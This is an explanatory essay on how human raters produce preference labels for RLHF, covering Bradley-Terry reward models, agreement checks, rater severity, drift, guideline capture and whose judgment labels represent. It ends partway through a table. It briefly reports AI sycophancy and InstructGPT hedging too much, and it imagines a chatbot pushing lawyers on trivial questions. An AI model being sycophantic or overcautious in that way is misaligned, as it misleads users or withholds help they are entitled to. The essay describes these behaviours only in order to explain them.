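# Rater severity, drift and guideline capture in human preference data for language models

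## How preference labels are made and what a reward model learns from them

A preference label records which of two or more responses from a language model a person judged better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to produce these labels and then use them to change how the models respond. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who judge the responses are called raters (many papers write "annotators" or "labelers"), and they work from written guidelines. The guideline author is whoever writes those guidelines, usually staff of the company training the model.

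Three parties have a stake in a preference label: the rater who chose, the guideline author who told the rater how to choose, and the people who will use the resulting model. They often want the same thing, such as a cake recipe that includes the flour. When they differ, the label follows one party's standard, and we can't tell whose from the recorded choice alone.

Companies collect preference labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good response. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, treats this as the core problem. It adds that the method is practical because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. RLHF comes fairly late in training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, pretraining first supplies knowledge and fluency, and instruction tuning then gets the model to answer questions at all. Preference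 tuning comes next and reshapes whole responses, followed by a further stage that works on problems with checkable answers.

### One label from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a landlord can keep a deposit because of a scuffed wall. The company takes this prompt from its logs, or pays someone to write one like it, and has its model produce two responses. Response A says directly that the landlord probably can't, since scuffs usually count as ordinary wear, and that the tenant should ask for an itemized list of deductions. Response B explains that the law varies from place to place and recommends a lawyer. Both responses should come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert notes that models phrase things differently, and that training is more robust when the labeled responses come from a closely related model.

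A rater sees responses A and B side by side. She personally prefers A, but the guideline for this invented project is to favor responses that send users to a professional on legal matters, so she marks B as slightly better. If several raters judged the same pair, the company combines their votes, for instance by majority.

The company then trains a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training adjusts it until the responses that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they passed over. Finally, the language model responds to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the same four steps of judging, aggregating, fitting a reward model and fine-tuning. Some newer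 methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the labels themselves, but they still leave open whose standard the labels reflect.

One choice about a deposit has almost no effect on the finished chatbot, but a few thousand choices made under the same guideline could lead it to recommend lawyers even to people who ask about parking tickets.

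### Who does the rating

Companies buy much of this work through intermediaries. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that it engages workers through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that, on one project, hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) cites an internal document under which OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some hired through a firm called Mercor. Google buys rating from several firms, including Accenture and formerly Appen, according to a Guardian report that Casilli reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in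 It)*.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists the people who do this work as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist in California who rated anonymized chats against a rubric, mostly in half-hour blocks, for $17 to $20 an hour. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes a former content marketer under the name Katya. On one Mercor project she judged, among other things, whether a chatbot had taken a suitable tone with users who seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practicing their English, but her labels can't establish whether those users would agree with her.

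Some labels don't record a considered judgment. One contractor told Cox they had chosen responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Others had lost their jobs for letting an AI model do the work. These few anonymous accounts don't show how common such labels are, but they explain why projects pay reviewers to check other raters.

Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches of preference labels over about six weeks. Buyer and vendor spend the first weeks working out what they want, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of those early batches than of later ones. Labs normally keep the detailed instructions private, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, so outsiders can seldom compare a finished model with the guideline its raters followed.

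### Rating one response, or choosing between two

A company can ask a rater to score a single response, say from 1 to 5, or to choose the better of two. Lambert illustrates both methods with the capital of France. A rater might give a sentence about Paris and the Eiffel Tower 4 out of 5, or might prefer a fuller answer to the single word "Paris".

To score a response, a rater needs a standard in mind for what deserves, say, a 4. Two raters can see the same merits in a response and still give it different scores. Choosing between two responses requires no such standard, which is a large part of its appeal. But a choice gives less information than a score, because the preferred response may still be bad. Raters sometimes face two wrong answers and pick the less wrong one.

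The two formats overlap in practice because many projects ask raters how much better the preferred response is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Labels in NVIDIA's public dataset HelpSteer3 range from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), according to *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025). Most developers discard these degrees and train only on which response was preferred. The deposit rater's "slightly better" would then count as much as another rater's "much better".

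### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to turn choices into scores dates from 1952 and bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each response a score r and ties the scores to choices by one equation:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. If A scores 1 higher, it predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time; a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds in A's favor by e, roughly 2.7. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them, and a reward of 4.2 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

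Training uses the equation to infer scores from raters' choices. Suppose the reward model initially scores the direct answer about the deposit at 1.4 and the cautious one at 0.4. It then predicts a 27% chance that a rater will pick the cautious answer, but the rater did pick it. The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, which here is about 1.31. It then adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the cautious answer's score and lower the other's. If the cautious answer eventually scores 1 point higher than the direct one, the penalty falls to 0.31. Because the same settings produce the scores of all responses, the adjustment also raises the scores of other cautious answers that no rater has seen.

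The equation has no term for the rater. It gives each response one score, as if all raters shared a single standard and differed only by chance. Suppose 73 of 100 raters choose A over B. All of them might lean mildly towards A and sometimes choose B, or 73 might choose A every time and 27 might choose B every time. The fitted gap between the two scores is 1 in both cases, but in the second it doesn't describe any individual rater's preference.

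Pooling raters with different tastes can even produce majority preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose three equal groups of raters compare a brief, a warm and a thorough response. The first group ranks them brief, warm, thorough; the second ranks them warm, thorough, brief; and the third ranks them thorough, brief, warm. Two thirds of the raters then prefer brief to warm, two thirds prefer warm to thorough, and two thirds prefer thorough to brief. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores all three responses the same and gives each a 50% chance of winning any comparison, even though every group has a definite ranking.

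According to Lambert, the single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the rater's culture and the interface the rater uses. Specialists in educational testing have long used models, such as the Rasch family, that can include a separate term for each rater, but ordinary reward models have no such term. Some recent reward models replace the Bradley-Terry score with a verdict on the responses generated by a language model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which these generative reward models generalized better to new material. They still learn from recorded preferences, though, and the change in method does not separate one rater's standard from another's.

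### How projects check their labels

Companies commonly check labels in two ways. One is inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same judgment on the same item. Raw agreement can overstate how consistent raters are, since two people flipping coins over pairs of responses would agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction for two raters, is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two raters agree on 80 of 100 pairs and each picks the left-hand response half the time, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If each picks the left-hand response 80% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 68 pairs by chance, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa of about 0.38.

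The other check uses gold labels, which are answers fixed in advance, usually by the guideline author. The company mixes items with gold labels into the ordinary work and measures how often each rater gives the expected answer. A rater may score low because they are careless or because they disagree with the guideline author, and the company cannot tell which from the score alone.

Both checks rest on two older ideas from the science of measurement, reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it on the same thing gives the same result. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong.

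Labels can go wrong in the same way. Suppose three raters label ten prompts like the one about the deposit, each with a direct response and a cautious one. They follow the guideline and choose the cautious response every time, then do the same a month later. They agree with one another, with their own earlier labels and with the gold labels on every item. If seven of the ten users who wrote the prompts wanted the direct response, the labels follow the guideline perfectly but match what users wanted only three times in ten, fewer than the five expected from choosing at random. The validity of the labels therefore depends on the claim they are used to support, and agreement among raters cannot establish it.

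Preference labels are subject to three problems that also occur when teachers grade essays. *Severity* is a rater's constant tendency to give lower ratings than other raters to the same outputs, as when one teacher grades every essay half a grade lower than a colleague would. *Drift* is a change over time in the standard that a rater or a whole pool applies, as when a teacher starts accepting weak conclusions after forty essays. *Guideline capture*, a working name and not an established term, means that labels follow the guideline author's standard where it departs from what users would choose. For example, a marking scheme awards points for quotations, every teacher applies it faithfully, and an essay full of quotations scores higher than one that people would rather read. Checking whether teachers agree would reveal the severe marker, but it would miss the problem with the marking scheme,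 and it would also miss drift if all the teachers became more lenient together.

### Human labels in 2026

Preference labels are now one of several sources of feedback for training language models. For some tasks, a program can check the output by running code or comparing a sum with the known answer. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with program-verifiable or rubric-based rewards as a standard stage of training. In that study, experts contributed tasks rather than comparisons, and training on software tasks from the data company Surge AI raised an NVIDIA model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%.

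Preference labels are still used where no such check exists, especially for style and taste. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes an RLHF stage whose data combine HelpSteer3, votes from the public website Arena and a synthetic safety set. *Nemotron-Cascade* and *Nemotron 3 Nano* had already used HelpSteer3, so the standard of one pool of raters can influence several models long after those raters have stopped labeling. Arena's votes come from visitors who compare responses to their own prompts. One reward model is therefore trained on judgments from two populations that worked under different instructions or none.

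AI models also act as raters, and they cost far less than people. Lambert writes that nobody outside the leading companies knows the exact balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it still uses human review to improve its models.

The larger change for human workers is the move towards written rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a particular prompt, each covering a distinct aspect of quality such as factual correctness or tone. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of feedback where answers cannot be verified. According to 凤凰网, several hundred people on Katya's first Mercor project invented user questions, wrote an ideal answer to each and then listed in detail what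 made it ideal. Someone doing that job is partly a guideline author, because they have a say over the criteria that a rater choosing between two responses lacks.

Rubrics still depend on preference labels, because researchers also use the labels to produce rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning* trains one model to write criteria and another to judge by them, and rewards both when the verdict matches the recorded preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses a similar method for long research reports, and finds that rubrics tailored to each question predict held-out human choices better than general human-written rubrics. A rubric writer trained on labels from the deposit project would presumably learn to list "recommends a lawyer" as a criterion.

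## Deciding whose judgment the labels should stand for

Before anyone writes a guideline, a project has to decide whose judgment its raters' labels should represent. Suppose a rater marks the direct answer about the deposit as better and the project's manager disagrees. If the rater's job was to choose as the company would, the manager can change the label. If the company hired her because she knows tenancy law, her choice is a reason for the manager to reconsider. If she sat on a panel of tenants whose decisions the company had promised to accept, changing the label would break that promise.

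Coyne, of the University of Toronto, calls these roles extension, evidence and authority. He argues that project teams rarely say which one they intend, although the choice affects almost every later step.

### What follows from each role

Under *extension*, raters apply the judgment of the designers (the people running the project, including the guideline author) to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. A rater should answer as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a label they think is wrong.

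Under *evidence*, designers learn something they didn't know from a rater's judgment. It may be a fact, such as whether scuffs count as ordinary wear in a given state, or a community's view, such as whether most tenants would find the cautious answer evasive. For community views, a company can look for people who can judge those views accurately, or it can survey a sample of the community and count the answers.

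Under *authority*, the raters' choice binds the company because of who they are. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature, which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. A lone rater doesn't have this authority. Coyne thinks a group might, if the company chooses its members at random or to represent the public, and agrees to be bound by their decision. To the objection that the company hires these people and designs their task, he replies that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them alone. The comparison holds only if the company leaves the raters alone too. In one of his examples, a 2022 method called jury learning, the method predicts how each rater in a dataset would judge an item, but the developer still decides which groups make up the jury.

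The table gives Coyne's recommendations, with questions adapted to the deposit example.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about community views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing raters | People likely to judge as the designers would; drop those who diverge too much | People with relevant expertise | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample |
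| Wording the question | Which response best fits our policy on legal questions? | Given what you know of tenancy law, which response is accurate? | Which response would most tenants prefer? | As a representative of tenants, which response should the chatbot give? |
| Checking quality | Designers' gold labels; agreement among raters | Agreement among raters | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Neither gold labels nor agreement |
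| Combining answers | Majority vote usually suffices | Majority vote usually suffices | Keep the percentages | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

The choice in the last row directly affects the reward model. Suppose seven of ten raters prefer the direct answer. If the company records only that the direct answer won, the Bradley-Terry penalty keeps shrinking as the gap between the two scores grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. If the company records 70%, the penalty is smallest at a gap of about 0.85, where the model predicts a 70% chance. Under extension, the three dissenting votes are probably mistakes, and the company loses little by dropping them. If the project is meant to measure what tenants think, those votes are part of the result.

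For factual questions, the case for majority voting rests on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the question concerns a counterintuitive point of tenancy law, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) points out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions of competence and independence, though weaker versions of the theorem exist.

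Hiring experts makes competent judgments more likely but doesn't guarantee them. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), projects with expert raters often leave the criteria open because the organizers don't think it's their place to prescribe them. Yet even experts sometimes judge citations lazily or by rules of thumb. The paper suggests clear rubrics for citations, or tools that help raters read the cited sources. With a rubric, however, the guideline author again sets part of the standard.

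### Which roles a project can combine

Coyne thinks extension and authority contradict each other. A representative panel has authority only if it judges independently of the company. A company practicing extension picks raters who agree with it, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they stray, and each of these steps removes some of that independence.

Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because a rater can't reliably follow two standards that differ. Coyne allows an exception when the designers themselves aim to track someone else's judgment. Their rule for the deposit project might be to prefer whichever answer most tenants would prefer. Extending the designers' judgment then means finding out what tenants prefer, so the company should pick raters for their knowledge of tenants, whether or not those raters think like its staff.

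This exception is easier to claim than to meet, because the gold labels would have to come from tenants. If staff write them by guessing what tenants want, raters who guess as the staff do will pass, and raters who know tenants better may fail.

Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows an analogy from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how courts select jurors.

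### Applying a rule or giving a view

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) draw an earlier, simpler distinction that partly overlaps with this one. They separate *prescriptive* annotation, in which raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines, from *descriptive* annotation, in which raters report their own beliefs. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive ones. They think neither is better, but that it is a mistake not to choose between them, because the labels then neither reflect one rule consistently nor record raters' opinions in a way a researcher could interpret.

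In a prescriptive project, disagreement means that raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and somebody should fix the problem. In a descriptive project, it may be a real difference of opinion or a slip, and the labels alone don't show which. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that preference datasets lose information about plural human values when their makers discard all disagreement as error. But preserving disagreement is expensive because each example needs many raters. Röttger and colleagues mention a toxicity study that collected judgments from 641 people on only 15 examples.

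Larger descriptive projects now exist, such as the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India ranked responses by their own preferences, values and interests. The project's paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), says that "preference" data often come from raters applying an external rubric instead.

Prescriptive annotation is close to Coyne's extension. Descriptive labels can be evidence about a community or an exercise of its authority, depending on whether the company is free to ignore them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI surveyed the public about its rules for model behavior but rejected some proposals as too risky, so the public supplied evidence but had no authority. A lawyer checking the deposit answer doesn't fit well into either of Röttger and colleagues' categories, because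 she is neither applying the company's belief nor reporting a personal taste.

### OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model, on human feedback to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that they were aligning the model to their raters' preferences and also to their own as researchers, because they wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

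To choose raters, the researchers labeled sensitive passages and ranked responses themselves, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also scored candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7. Their soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on both tests and a score of 6 for the written answers. They wanted a team that could recognize offensive speech about many groups, but for legal reasons could not hire by demographic category, so they asked candidates which topics and groups they felt able to judge. Any company that wants a representative pool of paid raters may face the same obstacle.

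The researchers also decided how much each quality should count. They had raters put helpfulness first when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also told raters to reward humility about what one knows, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions.

Coyne classes the project as extension, which seems mostly right. But the researchers also told raters to infer what the user who wrote each prompt had intended, which seems to fall under his exception for designers who want to track someone else's judgment. The screening measured agreement with researchers, who hadn't written the users' prompts either, so it didn't test that skill. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a rater's reading of a prompt could differ from what its author meant. For borderline cases in the final evaluation, they asked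 raters to choose the response they would rather receive from an assistant themselves. The same rater could therefore have to judge by the company's priorities, a stranger's intentions and her own taste. Coyne calls this fragmentation, and suspects that it partly explains why raters in such projects often disagree.

### Anthropic's assistant, 2022

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic described a different approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They said they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. The crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the model and chose between two replies at each turn, so those judging helpfulness knew what they had meant to ask. InstructGPT's raters usually didn't know what the writer of a prompt had meant.

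Bai and colleagues picked workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not filter them by agreement. When they later compared crowdworkers' choices with researchers' choices, the two matched about 63% of the time, which they called poor; chance would give roughly 50%. That rate would be a serious failure if the project were meant to extend the researchers' judgment, but if it were meant to learn what other people find helpful, the rate might mean only that researchers and crowdworkers wanted different things. Bai and colleagues also found that workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the choices in those conversations were harder.

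Coyne classes this project as evidence, partly because Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd." Early on, however, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Each worker normally judged her own conversation, so no majority formed on any single pair, and any pooling of judgments happened inside the reward model.

The company's standard also influenced the labels. Staff discussed difficult edge cases with the main group of workers on Slack, and a page of advanced instructions for the helpfulness task went well beyond asking which reply was more helpful. It told workers that the assistant should be polite, refuse highly inappropriate requests and, on important or sensitive questions, encourage people to seek expert advice. A worker who followed that page would have had a reason to prefer the cautious answer about the deposit, even if she would rather have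 received the direct one. The paper's opening pages give the impression that workers relied entirely on their own judgment.

### The case for a company standard

If raters apply a company's standard, outsiders know whom to hold responsible for it. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the chosen belief visible, so that people can challenge it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues that the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, helps people tell a fault from a deliberate decision and forces the company to make changes openly. But OpenAI notes that the Model Spec doesn't cover every internal policy distinction, and the argument for publishing a standard gives little support to companies that keep their rater guidelines secret, as most do.

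Another argument rests on law and expertise. Dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, with input from safety, policy and legal staff, while a freelancer labeling in half-hour blocks has no such help. This is a good reason to let specialists decide whether an answer is lawful or dangerous, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much caution a tenant wants, which a lawyer at an AI company may be badly placed to judge.

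A shared standard should also make labels more consistent, and Röttger and colleagues found in a small experiment that detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply. But Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles often conflict or leave a case open, so somebody still has to decide which consideration takes priority. Often the rater decides, and the single choice she records doesn't show how she used that discretion.

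*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends standards on more philosophical grounds. Raters in these projects typically judge how well a response does a particular job, such as following an instruction, not what is good for the user overall. An individual's preferences can also be incomplete, changeable or unacceptable to others. The paper therefore proposes aligning assistants with norms suited to their role, much as we expect a pharmacist to follow professional standards whatever a customer would like. I find this persuasive as an argument against treating every recorded preference as authoritative, but it doesn't follow that a company should write its own standards, since pharmacists' standards come from a profession and a regulator.

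### The case against, and some replies

The main objection is about legitimacy. As Steingrüber and Baum reconstruct it, reasonable people disagree deeply about how an AI system should behave, so nobody can justify a rule simply by showing that it is correct. A company that imposes its rule anyway subjects users to values they don't share. Giving everyone affected a say is meant to supply the missing justification.

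They think the strongest version of the worry concerns coercion, and that whether an assistant coerces people depends on their alternatives. An assistant that refuses to order meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, but it might if it were the only practical way to buy food. Similarly, a tenant who dislikes the cautious answer can try another chatbot, unless the others share the same standard. That is more likely than it looks, because datasets such as HelpSteer3 are reused.

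Public input also has difficulties. Any voting procedure needs rules that some people could reasonably reject, and what everyone can agree on may be too little to guide a model. Steingrüber and Baum favor combining expert judgment with public participation, at least for some uses, with safeguards against monopoly and AI systems that are too alike.

A related complaint is that guideline authors are a small and unrepresentative group. Bai and colleagues wrote that researchers alone should not decide how deployed models behave, and suggested that an independent organization might create the preference data. Steingrüber and Baum stress that RLHF is a way of putting norms into a model, whoever chose them. Another remedy could therefore be to keep trained raters and have them apply guidelines written by the public.

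Anthropic tried something close to this in 2023, with an AI model applying the rules. About 1,000 people proposed principles for a model's behavior, and the researchers reduced them to 75. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), about half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the model trained on it performed as well on various benchmarks and showed less bias. Someone still had to choose the participants and trim the list. *Living constitutions* (2026) raises the same difficulty about who writes the first draft of such a document and what makes that draft legitimate.

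Finally, a company can use raters to deflect blame. If it says its model reflects human preferences when its own staff choose the raters, write the rules and correct the answers, the raters seem responsible for results they had little control over. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering." A company can avoid it and still keep its own standard, as long as it says plainly whose standard it is.

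### Writing down the purpose

Coyne advises choosing a role separately for each quality rather than looking for one that suits a whole project. He would have the company mainly decide tone, judge offensiveness by evidence about community views, and leave medication doses to people who know the facts and politically controversial questions to a representative panel. This costs more, and somebody must still decide how much each quality counts when qualities conflict.

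A project should record these decisions before it collects a label, because almost any result can look good afterwards. A company that finds 63% agreement can call it healthy diversity if it never said what it was trying to measure. For each quality, the statement should cover:

- whose judgment the labels stand for, naming the population if it is a community;
- who wrote the standard, and who may overrule a rater;
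- how the company will choose raters and word the question;
- what disagreement will mean, and how the company will check and combine answers;
- who decides when qualities conflict;
- what the company may and may not claim about the labels in public.

For the deposit project, it might read:

> Raters apply our rule on when to recommend a lawyer. Our legal policy team wrote the rule and may correct any label. Tenancy lawyers, working separately, judge whether each answer states the law accurately. For directness and tone, the labels stand for the judgment of tenants who use the chatbot. We will recruit a sample of them, ask which answer they would rather receive, and keep the percentage who choose each one. We will not remove anyone for disagreeing with us. If tenants prefer an answer that breaks our rule, the head of legal policy will decide whether to change the rule and will publish the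 reason. We will not cite labels made under the rule as evidence of what tenants want.

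## Writing guidelines and measuring how much they decide

The statement of purpose for the deposit project fits in a paragraph. Raters need something longer, because they will compare thousands of pairs of responses that nobody foresaw. Each clause in their guidelines settles part of those choices in advance. Some clauses require raters to check a fact, such as whether a response cites a real statute. Others set a convention, like driving on the right, so that everybody does the same thing. Others settle a question of value, such as how far a tenant's wish for a straight answer should count against the risk of a wrong one. Guidelines usually state all three kinds as commands, so telling them apart takes some work.

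### Facts, conventions and values in real clauses

In a 2020 project, OpenAI had raters score summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2025) reprints the rubric. Under its accuracy rule, a summary could score at most 5 if it contained anything, however small, that was missing from the original text or contradicted it.

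Suppose a tenant posts that a landlord kept $400 over a scuffed wall, and the summary adds that the tenant lives in Ohio. Whether the post mentions Ohio is a question of fact, and two careful readers should agree on it. Capping the score at 5 is a convention, and 4 would have served as well. Defining "accuracy" as support in the post is also a convention. Under that definition, the summary can't score above 5 even if the tenant does live in Ohio, because the post never mentions it.

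The value judgment is harder to spot. A summary that leaves out one important piece of information gets a 4 for coverage. On these scales, then, a summary loses three points for omitting the tenant's actual question and two for adding a harmless detail about Ohio. Someone who reads summaries to decide which posts to open might reasonably think the added detail hardly matters.

The rubric also leaves a good deal to the rater's judgment. It doesn't describe a 6 for accuracy or give a formula for combining the separate scores into the overall quality score, where raters may also count anything else they feel is important. For choosing between two summaries, OpenAI gave raters a list of six qualities and asked them to give more weight to those near the top. It added that there were no firm rules for trading the qualities off, and that raters would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

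OpenAI published a pair of summaries about a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress as an example of a hard choice. The first summary conveyed more of her situation but misstated one of her worries, while the second was accurate but left out most of the story. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. All seven may have read both summaries correctly and differed only in criterion weighting, which is how much each quality counts in a rater's overall judgment.

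A firm rule doesn't guarantee that raters will agree. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement on 371 summaries that at least two people had rated, using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. Accuracy has the most mechanical rule and the highest kappa, but the top three values are too close to rank with confidence. More than a fifth of the paired accuracy scores still differed by over one point, which can happen when one rater misses an error that should cap the score.

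Safety clauses often depend on judgment more than they appear to. PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset from Peking University, covers 19 categories of harm. Under its ranking rule, as described in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), a response that is free of risk in all 19 categories always counts as safer than one that is unsafe in any of them. People had to choose those categories and decide that even a slight lapse in one is enough to rank a response below a risk-free one. The rule doesn't determine which response is safer when both are unsafe.

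Anthropic's 2022 instruction to refer people to experts on sensitive questions settles a question of value as well as one of manners.

A guideline author can sort the clauses of a draft into facts, conventions and values by imagining each one reversed. If a competent outsider could show that the reversed version was false, the clause states a fact, and an expert should check it. If nobody would mind the reversal as long as all raters switched together, the clause is a convention, and the author can settle it alone. If the reversal would leave some users worse off, or some would object to it, the clause expresses a value, and whoever the statement of purpose authorizes should decide it. In many companies, the statement will not name anyone.

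### Experiments that changed the instructions

In a small experiment, Röttger and colleagues showed that detailed guidelines can make raters agree more. Three sets of experiments bear on the separate question of whether instructions also push raters' answers in a particular direction, though none used chatbot responses.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, compared asking people for facts with asking them whether something broke a rule. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs and a policy for online comments, each of which prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code they took 2,000 images or short texts and collected 20 labels per item from each of two groups of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. One group marked which features were present without seeing the rule, and the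 researchers counted a person's answer as a violation if it included any of the three. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons.

In all four settings, people who only reported features produced more violations than people who judged violations directly, although the two methods should logically give the same answer. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling the first group what the judgment was about, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the gap, and neither did asking about compliance instead of violation in a smaller check. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm somebody, and see no such risk in merely describing something.

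The effect was strongest on contentious items, which the researchers defined as those where at least 20% of the feature-based labels went against the majority. In the meal setting, 63% of these items got significantly different labels under the two conditions. The effect was much weaker for comments, which were the only texts in the study and the items most like a chatbot's output. Only 3.5% of comments differed significantly when tested individually, no more than chance could produce at the usual 5% threshold, but the average difference across all comments was statistically significant.

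A company whose checklist asks raters "Does the response state a legal conclusion?" and then computes policy violations from their answers may end up with a stricter policy than its raters would have applied if asked "Does the response break our policy on legal conclusions?" The two questions look interchangeable, and the first looks more objective. This risk matters more as the use of rubrics grows.

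Worked examples can influence people too. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding. Crowdworkers had written most of the questions after reading a few examples. On average, about 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one dominant pattern, such as opening with "How long", and so did about 60% of the questions that workers then wrote. In the Quoref dataset, which tests whether a system can tell whom a pronoun refers to, 36% of the examples asked for somebody's name, and nearly 60% of the workers' questions did.

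That could be the natural way to ask such questions, so Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples in the instructions. The share of duration questions that used "how long" was 68% with samples and 38% without. For questions about who is who, the share asking for a name was 32% with samples and 8% without. Only 10 people took part, so the exact figures are imprecise, but both gaps are wide and in the same direction.

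These people were writing, whereas a rater picks between two finished answers and can't copy a phrase from the examples. But if the longer answer wins in all five of her worked examples, she could still learn that longer answers win. Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a large and varied pool of examples and showing each worker a different random selection. In a rating project, this also lets the company check later whether raters who saw different examples chose differently.

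The last set of experiments deliberately steered people's choices. Every RLHF method assumes something about how people turn what they want into a choice. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people fit that assumption. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining one for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. A person might favor the path that collected more points (higher partial return) or the one that wasted fewer opportunities (lower regret). These standards sometimes disagree, because the vehicle can pick up a coin while moving away from the goal.

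The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group they tried to steer towards one of the standards, and measured how well that standard predicted the participants' choices.

| What changed | People per group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each path's score on the chosen standard appeared on screen | 39 to 43 | Choices moved towards both standards (p < 0.01) |
| Training in how to apply the standard | 10 | Choices moved towards both standards (p < 0.01) |
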